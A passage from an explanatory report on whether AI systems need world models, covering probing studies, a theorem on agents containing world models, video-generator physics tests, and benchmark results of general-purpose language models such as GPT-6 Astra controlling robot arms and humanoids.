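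In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa's team had divided each axis of space into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. The network therefore started with no information that interval 3,500 was next to interval 3,501, and it never learned an accurate map of space. Liu's team used ordinary coordinates instead. They also made the network more robust by adding small random errors to the past positions during training, as Dreamer 4's developers did with video frames.

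The network then learned different things depending on how many past positions it was given. The scores for force and ellipse measure how well a linear probe could recover each from inside the network, where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse | Prediction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Larger |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | Smaller |

Two positions are enough because, over a short time Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

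next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Every sun in this experiment had the same mass, so the planet's current position determined its acceleration. With suns of different masses, the network would have needed more of the planet's past positions to work out how strong the pull was.

The network with the longer history represented forces less accurately but predicted orbits better, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction can therefore favour Kepler's ellipses over Newton's law of gravity. This is a problem for LeCun as well as for the LLM companies, since a JEPA also learns by making its predictions more accurate. Newton's law would work better in a situation absent from the training data, such as a planet passing between two suns, but training without such situations doesn't reward a network for learning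 the law.

### What a capable agent must contain

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that if an agent of any design can reach many different goals, an observer could reconstruct a model of its environment from its choices alone.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and that the probability of each result never changes. The agent sees the complete state, always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, and can eventually get from any state to any other. It can pursue goals made up of as many as n smaller goals in order, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, and P̂ the observer's estimate. Then

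|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a result has a 50% chance of happening and δ is 10%. If the agent can handle goals with 101 parts, the estimate is off by at most 7.5 percentage points. With 1,001 parts, it is off by at most 2.4 points. An agent that can complete longer tasks, or complete them more reliably, must therefore contain a more accurate model.

The proof works by offering the agent choices between goals. Suppose a push knocks a cup over 30% of the time. The agent gets 100 pushes and must choose whether to aim for at most k falls or more than k. A good agent will choose "at most k" if k is 60 and "more than k" if k is 10. By trying different values of k, an observer will find that the agent switches near 30, and can so estimate the probability without the agent making a prediction.

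An agent that only cares about the very next step is an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that it can choose perfectly without containing any information about these probabilities. They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The method recovered fairly accurate models even though the agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and can't see the whole state.

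Real environments still break some of the assumptions. For example, the agent can't get from every state to every other, because it can't restore a smashed cup.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan, or how developers should train it. Richens and colleagues conclude that the agent can't avoid learning a world model, so developers have less reason to avoid building one explicitly. The theorem supports LeCun's view that advanced agents need world models. But it applies equally to an LLM trained by trial and error, which would acquire a world model as a by-product of learning to reach its goals. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore cite the theorem to support their approach too.

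### Video generators and the laws of motion

OpenAI presented Sora in 2024 as evidence that larger video generators would learn physics. Later that year, Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested the idea in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* They trained their own generators on simulated balls that moved, fell and collided according to simple laws, so they knew exactly what was in the training data.

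The generators were almost perfect at speeds and sizes within the range of the training videos, but they failed outside it, and making them larger didn't fix this. More varied training data did make them better at handling new combinations of familiar objects. They seemed to imitate the most similar training video, with colour counting more than shape towards similarity. If all the blue objects in training had been squares, a blue ball could turn into a square.

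Physics-IQ, a test that Saman Motamed and colleagues published in January 2025, asks video generators to continue videos of real events such as collisions and flowing liquids. The researchers filmed each event twice and gave the generators the beginning. A generator would score 100% if its continuation was as close to the real one as the two real recordings were to each other. The best generator scored less than a third of that. Sora's videos looked the most realistic, but its score was among the lowest.

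Developers have since replaced all the generators tested in Physics-IQ, so its original scores don't measure the current ones. Kang's results may stay relevant for longer because the researchers controlled the training data, although their networks were far smaller than commercial generators.

In September 2025, Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a more optimistic case in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. The video generator Veo 3 could often follow written instructions to outline objects in a picture, solve small mazes or complete symmetrical patterns, without specific training for these tasks. It was much better at mazes than Veo 2. A language model may have contributed to the results by rewriting prompts before they reached Veo, but the team found that Gemini alone couldn't reliably solve the main tasks from the pictures.

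Tracing a route through a maze without crossing a wall requires some grasp of space, but not a correct estimate of weight or friction. Veo 3 could therefore be good at mazes and still get the cup wrong.

Researchers can look for the cause of such errors by editing a video model as they edited Othello-GPT. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) describes such a test for variants of Othello and for Rayworld, a simple environment in which the model generates frames. The researchers change the hidden state of the environment, make a matching change inside the model, and check whether the next frame is correct for the changed state. This distinguishes between a model that generates each frame from an internal state and one that only continues the sequence of images.

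### Do text and images lead to the same place?

If text and images both describe one world, networks trained separately on them might represent it in similar ways. Minyoung Huh and colleagues called this the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024, after finding that larger vision and language models represented data more similarly. A strong resemblance would weaken LeCun's argument that text captures too little of the world, because it would mean that text had taught a network much of what it could have learned from images.

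LeCun has now contributed to this research with *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026), which used a test with 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each picture, the test finds the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly. It then finds the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly to that picture's caption, and counts how many belong to the same ten pictures. The score is the average fraction in common, which would be about 0.01 by chance.

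Balestriero and LeCun trained a JEPA on text alone. In training, it had to give similar representations to different descriptions of the same picture, such as "a dog runs on the beach" and "a puppy plays by the sea". They compared it with networks of the same size that learned from the same texts in other ways, and with much larger LLMs:

| Text model | Parameters | Agreement with the vision model DINOv2 |
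|---|---|---|
| JEPA, different descriptions of one picture | 109 million | 0.184 |
| JEPA, two altered copies of one description | 109 million | 0.088 |
| Next-token prediction on the same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |

The best JEPA beat LLMs more than 600 times its size. It also matched the small next-token model's score with 1/42 as many training samples. The explanation is that two descriptions of a scene have little in common except the scene, whereas the beginning and end of a document also share the author's style. A network that learns to continue documents therefore uses some of its capacity on style. The paper proves that, in an idealised world, JEPAs trained separately on text and images in this way learn the same representation, apart from a rotation.

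But the resemblance is small. A score of 0.184 means the two models agree on fewer than two of the ten nearest neighbours. One of the four training runs reached only 0.121, although the average of all four, 0.168, was higher than any LLM's score in the comparison. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 date from 2024, and newer LLMs might score higher.

A more serious limitation is that an AI model that could see the pictures wrote two of the three descriptions of each one, so the JEPA learned indirectly from vision. In a smaller experiment, its score fell from 0.107 to 0.060 when the researchers replaced these descriptions with a paraphrase of the original caption made without looking at the picture. The JEPA's training also used information about which texts describe the same picture, which ordinary LLM training lacks. That information can't explain the whole advantage, though, because a next-token model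 in another experiment hardly improved when it received pairs of captions of the same picture.

The result supports LeCun's claim that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn about scenes. It also makes his complaint about text harder to defend, because the best model in his own comparison received only text, although some of that text came from a model with visual input. The disagreement is then more about which texts a network receives and what it has to predict from them than about text itself.

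Balestriero and LeCun note that their analysis excludes JEPAs that predict the result of an action, the kind LeCun wants for robots. Their method also rewards a network for ignoring the camera's viewpoint, because captions rarely mention it. But a robot reaching for a cup has to know where its camera is, so a representation that agrees perfectly with text could be worse for controlling the robot.

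### Which world model does each side need?

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls LLMs implicit world models, because they learn regularities of the world without explicitly learning what each action does. It reserves "explicit" for models that learn to link actions to outcomes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also points out that an LLM can learn to predict actions and their results if both appear in its training sequences. The people in this dispute need different things from the term:

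| What "having a world model" can mean | How to test for it | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Representing the current state | Read the state from the network, change it and see whether the output follows | Anyone who argues that LLMs learn more than patterns of words |
| Containing enough information to predict what actions will do | Reconstruct the results of actions from the agent's choices | OpenAI and Anthropic, if their models are to control robots |
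| Having a separate predictor to consult before acting | Inspect the design, then remove the predictor and see whether performance drops | LeCun |
| Producing an explicit 3D state that people and other programs can use | Measure the generated scene against the real one | Fei-Fei Li |
| Representing the laws that produce the data | Change the conditions and see whether the same law still gives the right answer | Scientists who want AI to discover new laws |

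Othello-GPT is good evidence against the claim that language models can only learn surface patterns, but it doesn't show that an LLM can control a robot. Nor does the failure to find Newton's law show that a robot needs a separate world model, because a robot can clear a table with a rough sense of how far cups slide, just as people could catch balls long before Newton.

LeCun's claim is about design, so he needs evidence that a separate predictor works better than what an LLM learns internally. An accurate map inside a taxi model doesn't refute him, because the model still lost track of its location on the map. But Richens's theorem makes one version of his position hard to defend. If LLM agents learn to reach many long-term goals in a physical environment, they must contain a model of that environment, even if nobody designed one, to the extent that the theorem's assumptions hold there.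 LeCun would have to argue either that LLM agents will keep failing at such goals or that a system with a separate world model would reach them with less data and computing power.

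## What happened when language models were put in control of robots?

LeCun's case against LLMs depends partly on them continuing to fail at physical tasks. Roboticists got a good chance to test this in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that could steer a robot arm without help from a model trained to control robots. Research groups quickly connected it to arms, hands and humanoids, mostly in simulation. Astra beat specialised robot models at tasks that depend on understanding an instruction or a scene, but did worse on tasks that required precise contact. It was also slow and expensive. By late November, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic performed much better than Astra, but they still couldn't reliably load a dishwasher.

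### From giving orders to moving the arm

LLMs were used with robots before ChatGPT existed. In SayCan, a Google system from April 2022, a person could ask a robot to clean up a spill, and an LLM would break the job into steps such as fetching a rag. Other software had to turn each step into movements, which proved to be the bigger obstacle, according to Williams (2026) in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

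In 2023, Google built RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA), to control robots. Its researchers took an LLM that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, so that it could turn a picture and an instruction into the gripper's next position and rotation. RT-2's largest version produced only one to three commands a second. Later systems often used a large, slow LLM to plan and a smaller, faster VLA to move the arm.

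World-action models are a newer kind of specialised robot model. They predict video as well as movement:

VLA: movements = π(images, instruction)

World-action model: (movements, future images) = π(images, instruction)

The hope is that a network which has to generate video of a cup falling will also learn not to push the cup too far. In this simple form, though, a world-action model can produce a single movement together with a video of its expected result, which isn't planning in LeCun's sense. V-JEPA 2-AC did plan in that sense, by predicting the results of hundreds of possible moves and choosing the best. Huxiu reports that robotics start-ups were still arguing over which of the two designs would win when Astra arrived.

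### One turn of the control loop

Astra took over the VLA's job of choosing each movement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, describe how this worked on a simulated robot with two arms:

1. Astra receives pictures from three cameras, along with the positions of the grippers and the angles of the joints. It gets no measurements of depth.
2. It reasons about what to do next, then requests a position, rotation and opening for one or both grippers. The only alternative is to give up.
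3. Conventional software rejects impossible requests, works out the joint angles and plans a path.
4. The robot moves. Astra gets new pictures and a report of how far each gripper ended up from its target, and the loop starts again.

Engineers call the calculation of joint angles inverse kinematics. For an arm that moves in a flat plane and has two segments of lengths a and b, the elbow's angle follows from the target position (x, y):

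cos(elbow angle) = (x² + y² − a² − b²) / 2ab

If both segments are 30 cm long and the target is 30 cm forward and 30 cm up, the right-hand side is zero, so the elbow bends by 90 degrees. Real arms have more joints and need longer calculations. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) describes a similar set-up, in which a program called cuRobo plans the path.

None of this software can recognize a cup, so if Astra misjudges the cup's position by 2 cm, the arm will be off by the same 2 cm. Zhang and colleagues also left out ready-made commands such as "pick" and "place", because these would have done part of the task for the model.

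### Blocks, puzzle pieces and clamps

The best-known early trial used two physical robot arms and the same kind of loop. The testing project RoboCurve asked Astra to put a red block in a bowl, and Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 8 of 20. With so few attempts, Astra's true success rate could be between about 75% and almost 100%, but its lead over Claude is too large to be due to chance.

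Astra did much worse when it had to fit a round puzzle piece into its slot, succeeding in only 2 of 20 attempts. It often found the piece, gripped the knob and carried it to the right place, then failed over the last few millimetres. The slot allows hardly any error in position or angle, whereas a bowl will catch a block that lands slightly off centre.

Toloka, which supplies AI training data, compared ways of using Astra on a real two-armed robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes two tests of 20 fixed scenes each. In the easier test, the robot had to put one object into one container. In the harder test, it had to pick the right object out of three and put it into the correct one of two containers.

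Astra first wrote a conventional control program, which found the objects with separate vision software and planned the movements. The program succeeded in 60% of the easy scenes and 30% of the hard ones, and almost always failed on unusual shapes such as clamps. When Astra chose from a list of preset movements, using text descriptions of the scene, it succeeded only 25% of the time on the easier test. When it looked at the pictures and steered the arm itself, it succeeded in 90% of the hard scenes. A model that looks again after each movement can adjust its grip on awkward objects that a program written beforehand would have to anticipate.

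*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results on a wider range of real tasks. Astra was reliable at basic picking and placing, but its overall success rate without demonstrations was 40%, and it failed some tasks every time. The team also built a simulated test, LIBERO-GeoMotion, in which the instructions are easy to understand but the robot has to move and rotate objects precisely. Astra succeeded in 11.1% of those trials.

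### Against models built for robots

Zhang and colleagues compared Astra with 40 specialised models on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks for a two-armed robot. Astra attempted each task 50 times, for a total of 2,100 attempts, and ranked first with an average success rate of 22.5%. The table compares it with DM0.5, the best of the specialised models, and OpenWAM-α, a world-action model that came fifth.

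| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | OpenWAM-α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation to changed scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% | 14.8% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 9.3% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 25.3% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 9.1% |
| Open-ended tasks | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 11.9% |

Astra leads overall because of its scores in two rows, and DM0.5 did better in the other three. Results on individual tasks are even more uneven. Astra solved an equation with blocks in 40% of attempts, while no specialised model ever solved it. In a mahjong task, Astra could pick out the tile that matched its opponent's but never completed the move, which the best specialised model completed 90% of the time.

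Astra also had one advantage in the comparison, because the researchers gave it a written description of each task and its scoring stages. The specialised models, whose scores came from the public leaderboard, did not have that text.

The robot maker Galbot ran a more direct comparison with world-action models in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). It chose ten tasks from RoboLab, another simulated benchmark, and tried each five times. Most involved picking up an object and putting it somewhere. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials. DreamZero, a world-action model that generates video and movements together, succeeded in 17. The VLA π0.5, made by the start-up Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 18. RoboLab provides no training data for its tasks, so all three models had to rely on their earlier training.

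Predicting video didn't give DreamZero an advantage over π0.5 on unfamiliar tasks, and Astra's broader knowledge helped far more. On RoboDojo, however, OpenWAM-α was three times as successful as Astra at long sequences and more than twice as successful at precise work. That is a reasonable argument for keeping world-action models, but not necessarily for predicting video, since some VLAs did even better at both kinds of task. Galbot's RoboLab comparison included no JEPA, so it doesn't test LeCun's design.

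Nvidia's researchers used the larger RoboLab-120. Their study, *Astranomy*, is by J. X. Yang and two colleagues, according to the references in *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (2026). Astra succeeded in 66.3% of trials when it controlled the robot directly. This rose to 74.8% when it was connected to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which kept track of earlier steps and supplied tools. 虎嗅 reports that Astra outperformed the specialised models on the same benchmark in both setups and that, with Codex, vague instructions worked almost as well as standard ones. This would be useful in homes, where people often give vague instructions.

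Galbot also compared Astra with agents that use world models. Astra beat the published results of the other methods, including the 2023 version of Dreamer, on 13 of the 30 tasks in HumanoidBench, a benchmark for simulated humanoids. But Astra gave commands to pretrained controllers that moved the robot's whole body, so its results weren't due to the LLM alone.

### More attempts, more practice

Astra's benchmark scores depend heavily on the test conditions. On RoboDojo, Zhou and colleagues measured 26.9% with their own control software, while *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), by a joint research team, reports 81.9%.

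The joint team made two changes. Before the test, it had Astra study the demonstrations that developers normally use to train specialised models and write itself a package of notes, reference movements and small programs. It also allowed Astra up to ten times the usual number of steps. The extra steps roughly tripled Astra's success rate on RoboDojo, because they let it detect a failed grasp and try again.

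The advantage shrinks outside a simulator. On real robots, the team found that Astra could less easily raise its success rate by taking extra steps, because of safety, mechanical limits and the need to act in real time. A robot arm can try again after dropping a block, but not after smashing a cup. Good demonstrations are also expensive to collect, and they helped less the more the new task differed from the old ones. Zhang and colleagues found that showing Astra one example of a task lowered its overall success rate.

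Nvidia's ASPIRE goes further by letting a model learn from its own failures. The model writes a control program, runs it, examines the recorded images, grasps and collisions, and corrects the code. ASPIRE saves successful fixes in a library of skills for later use. 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026) reports that ASPIRE succeeded on 99% of LIBERO-Pro's 80 simulated tasks after Nvidia's researchers switched it to Astra. This figure doesn't measure the same thing as Toloka's much poorer result with code, which came from real scenes where Astra had written the program in advance.

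Specialised models can also work with Astra. In another of Galbot's tests, π0.5 proposed movements on ten RoboDojo tasks, and Astra accepted them or substituted its own. Together they succeeded in 24 of 50 trials, with Astra supplying only 14% of the steps, compared with 13 for Astra alone. With multi-fingered robot hands, Astra alone scored 17 out of 100, π0.5 scored 44 and the combination scored 62. Robot data evidently still provides some knowledge about contact that Astra lacks, although π0.5's help made no real difference on the simpler RoboLab tasks.

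### Claude, Gemini and the dishwasher

Other companies' models soon caught up with the first Astra. After the initial ASPIRE results, Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better than Astra, and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 offered better value, according to 虎嗅. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that sells evaluations of robot models, combines many benchmarks into one rating. By that rating, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first and Claude Fable 5.2 second on November 23, ahead of every specialised model.

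A 400-point lead in this index means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra rated 317 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, or about six times the odds. Google's Gemini improved more slowly. Gemini 4 Carbon rated 70 points higher than Gemini 4 Argon, or about one and a half times the odds, even though Gemini's coding had improved more than Astra's.

Two days later, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The models had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code they wrote. They then attempted each task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 final attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 completed 43.

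Astra never failed at playing the toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting parts onto a moving cart. In one of Zhang's earlier trials, the first Astra had missed a moving object on a conveyor. The household chores went badly. Across all the models, 90 attempts at the dishwasher left only five dishes in the rack, and no attempt at the laundry ended with any of it in the washing machine.

The results so far support LeCun's dishwasher example. They were poor even though each attempt involved a single dish, which is much easier than the job he has in mind. But they could be due to the simulated hands or the lack of practice as well as to the language models.

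### Delay, cost and contact

Williams writes that Astra pauses for seconds before each movement. A cup that falls from a 75 cm table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so a robot that waits for Astra cannot catch it. Someone may also move a cup that is standing still before the arm starts moving.

Walking is harder still, because a legged robot has to correct its balance many times a second. Galbot had Astra try to guide a simulated robot over an obstacle course. One 30-second run took 250 calls to the model, averaging 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total. The simulator paused the physics while Astra reasoned, which is impossible in the real world, but Astra still failed to reach the goal in any of five attempts. 机器之心 describes another experiment in which Astra set the joints of a simulated robot dog 50 times a second and needed 250 calls for five seconds of walking.

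Giving the fast work to another controller solves part of this problem. The joint team had a real humanoid handle objects while a separate controller ran its legs. World models can be slow planners too, and V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each move. But V-JEPA 2-AC ran on one graphics card, whereas Astra is too large to fit on board a robot.

The cost varies with the task. RoboCurve's trials cost $0.94 per run with Astra and $2.12 with Claude Fable 5.1, according to Blanco (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Robots*. Toloka paid about $5 per episode. On the hardest tasks in RoboDojo's tests with real robots, the best LLM fully completed one in ten, Playground reports, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. Most of that pays for failures:

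cost per completed task = cost per attempt / success rate

An attempt therefore costs about $11.50. If the success rate rose to 90%, a completed task would cost about $13 even without cheaper models. Playground calculates that the rate could reach 90% within a year if progress continues at the pace seen since September. At the slower pace of the past two years, the best model would complete only about a quarter of these tasks. The faster forecast rests on only three months of progress, and $13 a task would still be too expensive for most jobs.

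Contact is difficult for different reasons. A camera shows where a gripper is, but not how hard it is pressing. When Zhou and colleagues gave Astra readings from touch sensors, it could use them to correct its movements, so better sensors might help. Specialised models have trouble with contact too. 机器之心 reports that Physical Intelligence has found that picking up a screwdriver is easy, but lining it up quickly with a 3 mm screw takes extra practice by trial and error.

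Astra also misses the results of its own actions. In one of Zhang's trials it knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block, and in Galbot's it reported that an egg was standing upright when the egg lay on its side. The joint team found that it could lose track of changes it had made, such as opening a refrigerator. In Zhang's tests on real robots, unsafe movements damaged equipment.

### Did general training carry over?

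Astra may have succeeded because training on text, images, code and computer use also taught it about the physical world. The title of *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) alludes to an essay by Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat those built on human knowledge of a field. Playground's data offers some support, since LLMs that were better at coding were usually better at controlling robots. Across 21 models, the rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

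Conventional software alone can't explain the results with robot arms, because they depended on which model was in control. When Zhang and colleagues gave both models the same tools, Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts and the older GPT-5.5 in only 0.9%. Sceptics can object that the model only calls tools while conventional software does the physical work, and this is partly true of the humanoids, whose balance depended on other controllers.

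GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are much better at controlling robots than their coding scores would predict, and general training may not be the reason. Playground suspects that the companies now train them specifically to control robots, though it says that public results can't settle whether they do. 机器之心 describes the first Astra as a model without special training for robots. But OpenAI was already recording robot movements by January 2026, and outsiders can't tell whether it used any of those recordings to train its general-purpose models.

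If they did, robot data would still matter, and the newest LLMs would be closer to VLAs than they appear. OpenAI could still be right to use one model for everything, but there would be reason to doubt that such a model can learn to control robots without much robot data.

Whether Astra understands physics is a separate question. It can build a kind of world model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played unfamiliar games by working out their mechanics and writing them down as logical rules. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But the way a puzzle piece catches on the edge of its slot is harder to capture in a few lines of text than the rules of a game.

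LeCun objects that an LLM doesn't have to predict the consequences of an action before taking it. Zhou and colleagues found this weakness in Astra, listing planning that accounts for consequences among the areas where it failed to turn its understanding of a task into action. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious, noting that they can't tell from their results whether the cause is a lack of physical knowledge, poor perception or awkward controls. A good test would give Astra a world model that predicts the result of each movement, keep everything else the same, and see whether it stops knocking over the tower.

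### How roboticists reacted

In July 2026, two months before Astra came out, Yao Maoqing of the Chinese robot maker Agibot estimated that the industry might need 100 million hours of robot data before robots could follow open-ended instructions and do everyday tasks 70–80% of the time. 董 reports the forecast in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！智元姚卯青：先跨过数据、表征与闭环“三堵墙”*. Ten thousand robots recording day and night would take more than a year to collect that much. Astra's 74.8% in Nvidia's test suggests that other kinds of data can replace some of those hours, but it doesn't refute Yao's estimate, because the test was a simulation with mostly short tasks.

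Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, said his biggest mistake of the past decade or more had been not believing in AI enough, and that GPT-7 might solve robot intelligence outright, according to Huxiu. Jim Fan, who leads Nvidia's robotics research, called the change a "0 to 1 tsunami". Zeeshan Zia, a scientist at Amazon, said the leading company in robotics AI might turn out to be OpenAI rather than a specialist such as Physical Intelligence.

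Researchers who spoke to Williams were divided. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought one large model could both reason and move a robot well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton said Astra would not "just take over everything", because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes. Williams expects Astra to be useful in the meantime for creating simulations and training data, which would also help its specialised competitors.

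The investor Chen Zhe described a similar split at IROS, a large robotics conference in late September. By his account, about a third of people there thought language models would eventually solve everything. The largest group expected general-purpose and specialised models to share the work, and the rest thought general-purpose models would never really master the physical world.

A month after Astra's release, LeCun still said in Seoul that LLMs lack a reliable grasp of physical cause and effect. Astra's failures with puzzle pieces and towers support his view, but the trials also make the strongest form of his position harder to defend. GPT-5.5 could barely control a robot arm, and its successor beat 40 models built for that purpose.

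## Where do other companies, researchers and investors stand?

LeCun and Li doubt that scaling LLMs is enough, and several other well-known researchers reject plain scaling for reasons that have little to do with video or 3D scenes. Many companies in this field build both LLMs and world models. Meta has invested heavily in LLMs since LeCun left, while Nvidia supplies tools to developers of both.

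### Meta without LeCun

In June 2025, while LeCun was still at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg put the company's AI teams into a new superintelligence division led by Alexandr Wang, who had built the data-labelling company Scale AI. The division included FAIR, the laboratory LeCun had founded. Zuckerberg wrote in a memo obtained by Fortune (2025) that superintelligence was "coming into sight". In August, Wang split the division into four teams. His own team, TBD Lab, took charge of the LLMs, while FAIR kept its long-term research, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division but none at TBD Lab. LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the people Meta had hired for the project were "completely LLM-pilled".

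The division's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and accepts images as well as text. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* calls it the first step on the company's scaling ladder. Kahn (2026) reported that it was competitive with the leading models on many tasks but did not beat them on every task. In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the next step, a model for personal and professional agents.

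Zuckerberg told the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, that at the end of 2025 he was preparing to commit $100 billion or $200 billion even though "we haven't seen the models yet". Witman (2026) reports in *A 44-minute call and a memo* that Meta's finance chief had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

Some of Meta's work on world models continued after the reorganisation. *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (2026) cites V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to the model that picked up cups. Judging by its paper's title, V-JEPA 2.1 is meant to produce better "dense features", which describe each small part of a picture instead of the scene as a whole. A robot needs these to find the handle of a cup. But LeCun and Michael Rabbat, both now at AMI Labs, co-wrote the V-JEPA 2.1 paper, so it is weak evidence that Meta will continue the work. In June 2026 Meta's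 new head of AI research, Dawn Song, named "economically valuable" agents as the next frontier (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*).

Other groups are developing JEPA further. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, describes a variational JEPA that predicts a range of outcomes instead of a single one. This could supply the variable z that LeCun wanted and his robot models lack, but its developers have so far tested it only in theory and on toy problems. The survey also cites a study that used probes to compare video models. The study found that training to predict, not to reconstruct, made the models' latents informative about actions, which supports LeCun's case against generating every pixel.

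### xAI and Nvidia

Elon Musk's xAI is mainly an LLM company. In October 2025, Musk gave Grok 5, its next major model, a 10% chance of reaching AGI. The same month, the Financial Times reported that xAI had hired researchers from Nvidia to build world models, with video games as one of the first uses. Musk promised an AI-generated game by the end of 2026. His car company, Tesla, has described a neural network that generates what a car's cameras would see depending on how the car steers. Tesla uses it to test driving software, a much narrower use than LeCun has in mind for world models.

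Nvidia earns money whichever approach succeeds, because both need chips. In January 2025 it introduced Cosmos, a family of models that developers can download and adapt to their own robots and cars. Nvidia said it had trained the first versions on 20 million hours of video. Cosmos Predict generates what happens next in a scene. Cosmos Transfer turns a scene's layout, such as a map of distances from a conventional simulator, into a realistic video with the same layout.

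A developer who wants to teach a robot not to push a cup off a table can use a physics engine to calculate when the cup tips, then use Cosmos Transfer to show the same push in a hundred different kitchens. Cosmos Transfer supplies only the appearance, so it is less likely to introduce errors in the physics. A robot trained on these videos should also work better against unfamiliar backgrounds.

The family also includes Cosmos Reason, a language model that takes video as input and reasons about it in words. Nvidia made one version by further training Qwen2.5-VL, an LLM from the Chinese company Alibaba. Nvidia has also connected GPT-6 Astra to its own robot software. Huxiu (虎嗅) reports that in October 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced a humanoid robot built with Agile Robots as a standard design for the industry and due in early 2027. Nvidia has invested in AMI Labs and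 World Labs, but also in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

### The Chinese laboratories

Chinese LLM developers have been slower than OpenAI to use general-purpose models to control robots. In October 2026, Huxiu (虎嗅) wrote that Alibaba's Rynn models, ByteDance's GR models and Zhipu's ZR-0 all still took the specialised approach. These companies have strong language models, so they could switch quickly. DeepSeek, another LLM developer, has bought shares in the robot maker Unitree, but the investment is not evidence that it is building its own robot model.

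The specialised route is not going especially well for Chinese robotics companies. Tang Wenbin, founder of 原力灵机, said in summer 2026 that no open robot model from a Chinese company was as good to use as π0.5, the American model that Astra later beat on RoboLab. Wang Xingxing of Unitree told the World Robot Conference in August that robots' main problem was their failure to generalise, and that his company was developing its own model to solve it. By October he thought OpenAI's next model might solve the problem.

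Chinese hardware makers may gain whether language models or world models prevail. Anthropic ran its robot experiments on a robot dog from Unitree and a drone from DJI, both Chinese companies. 虎嗅 expects makers of robot bodies and hands to benefit if general-purpose models keep improving.

Chinese labs have also released world models. In July 2025 Tencent released HunyuanWorld, which turns text or a picture into a 3D scene, for anyone to download. Three months later the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published Emu3.5, which is hard to place on either side of the argument. Its developers call it a world model, but it learned by predicting the next token, as an LLM does. Most of its 10 trillion training tokens came from video frames and the words spoken over them, so LeCun could not object that it learned from text alone. He would still object that it has to predict pictures in detail.

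### Sutton and Silver: learning from experience

Richard Sutton, whose 1990 program Dyna learned from simulated steps through a maze, thinks LLMs learn to predict the wrong thing. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. An LLM in use also doesn't learn from unexpected outcomes, because its parameters no longer change. Supporters of scaling often quote Sutton's 2019 essay on general methods, "The Bitter Lesson". But he expects LLMs to become another example of that lesson, because they depend on human knowledge and he thinks systems that learn from experience will overtake them.

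His own method, temporal-difference learning, shows what he means by experience. The machine keeps an estimate V(s) of the total reward it can expect from state s. After each action it corrects the estimate:

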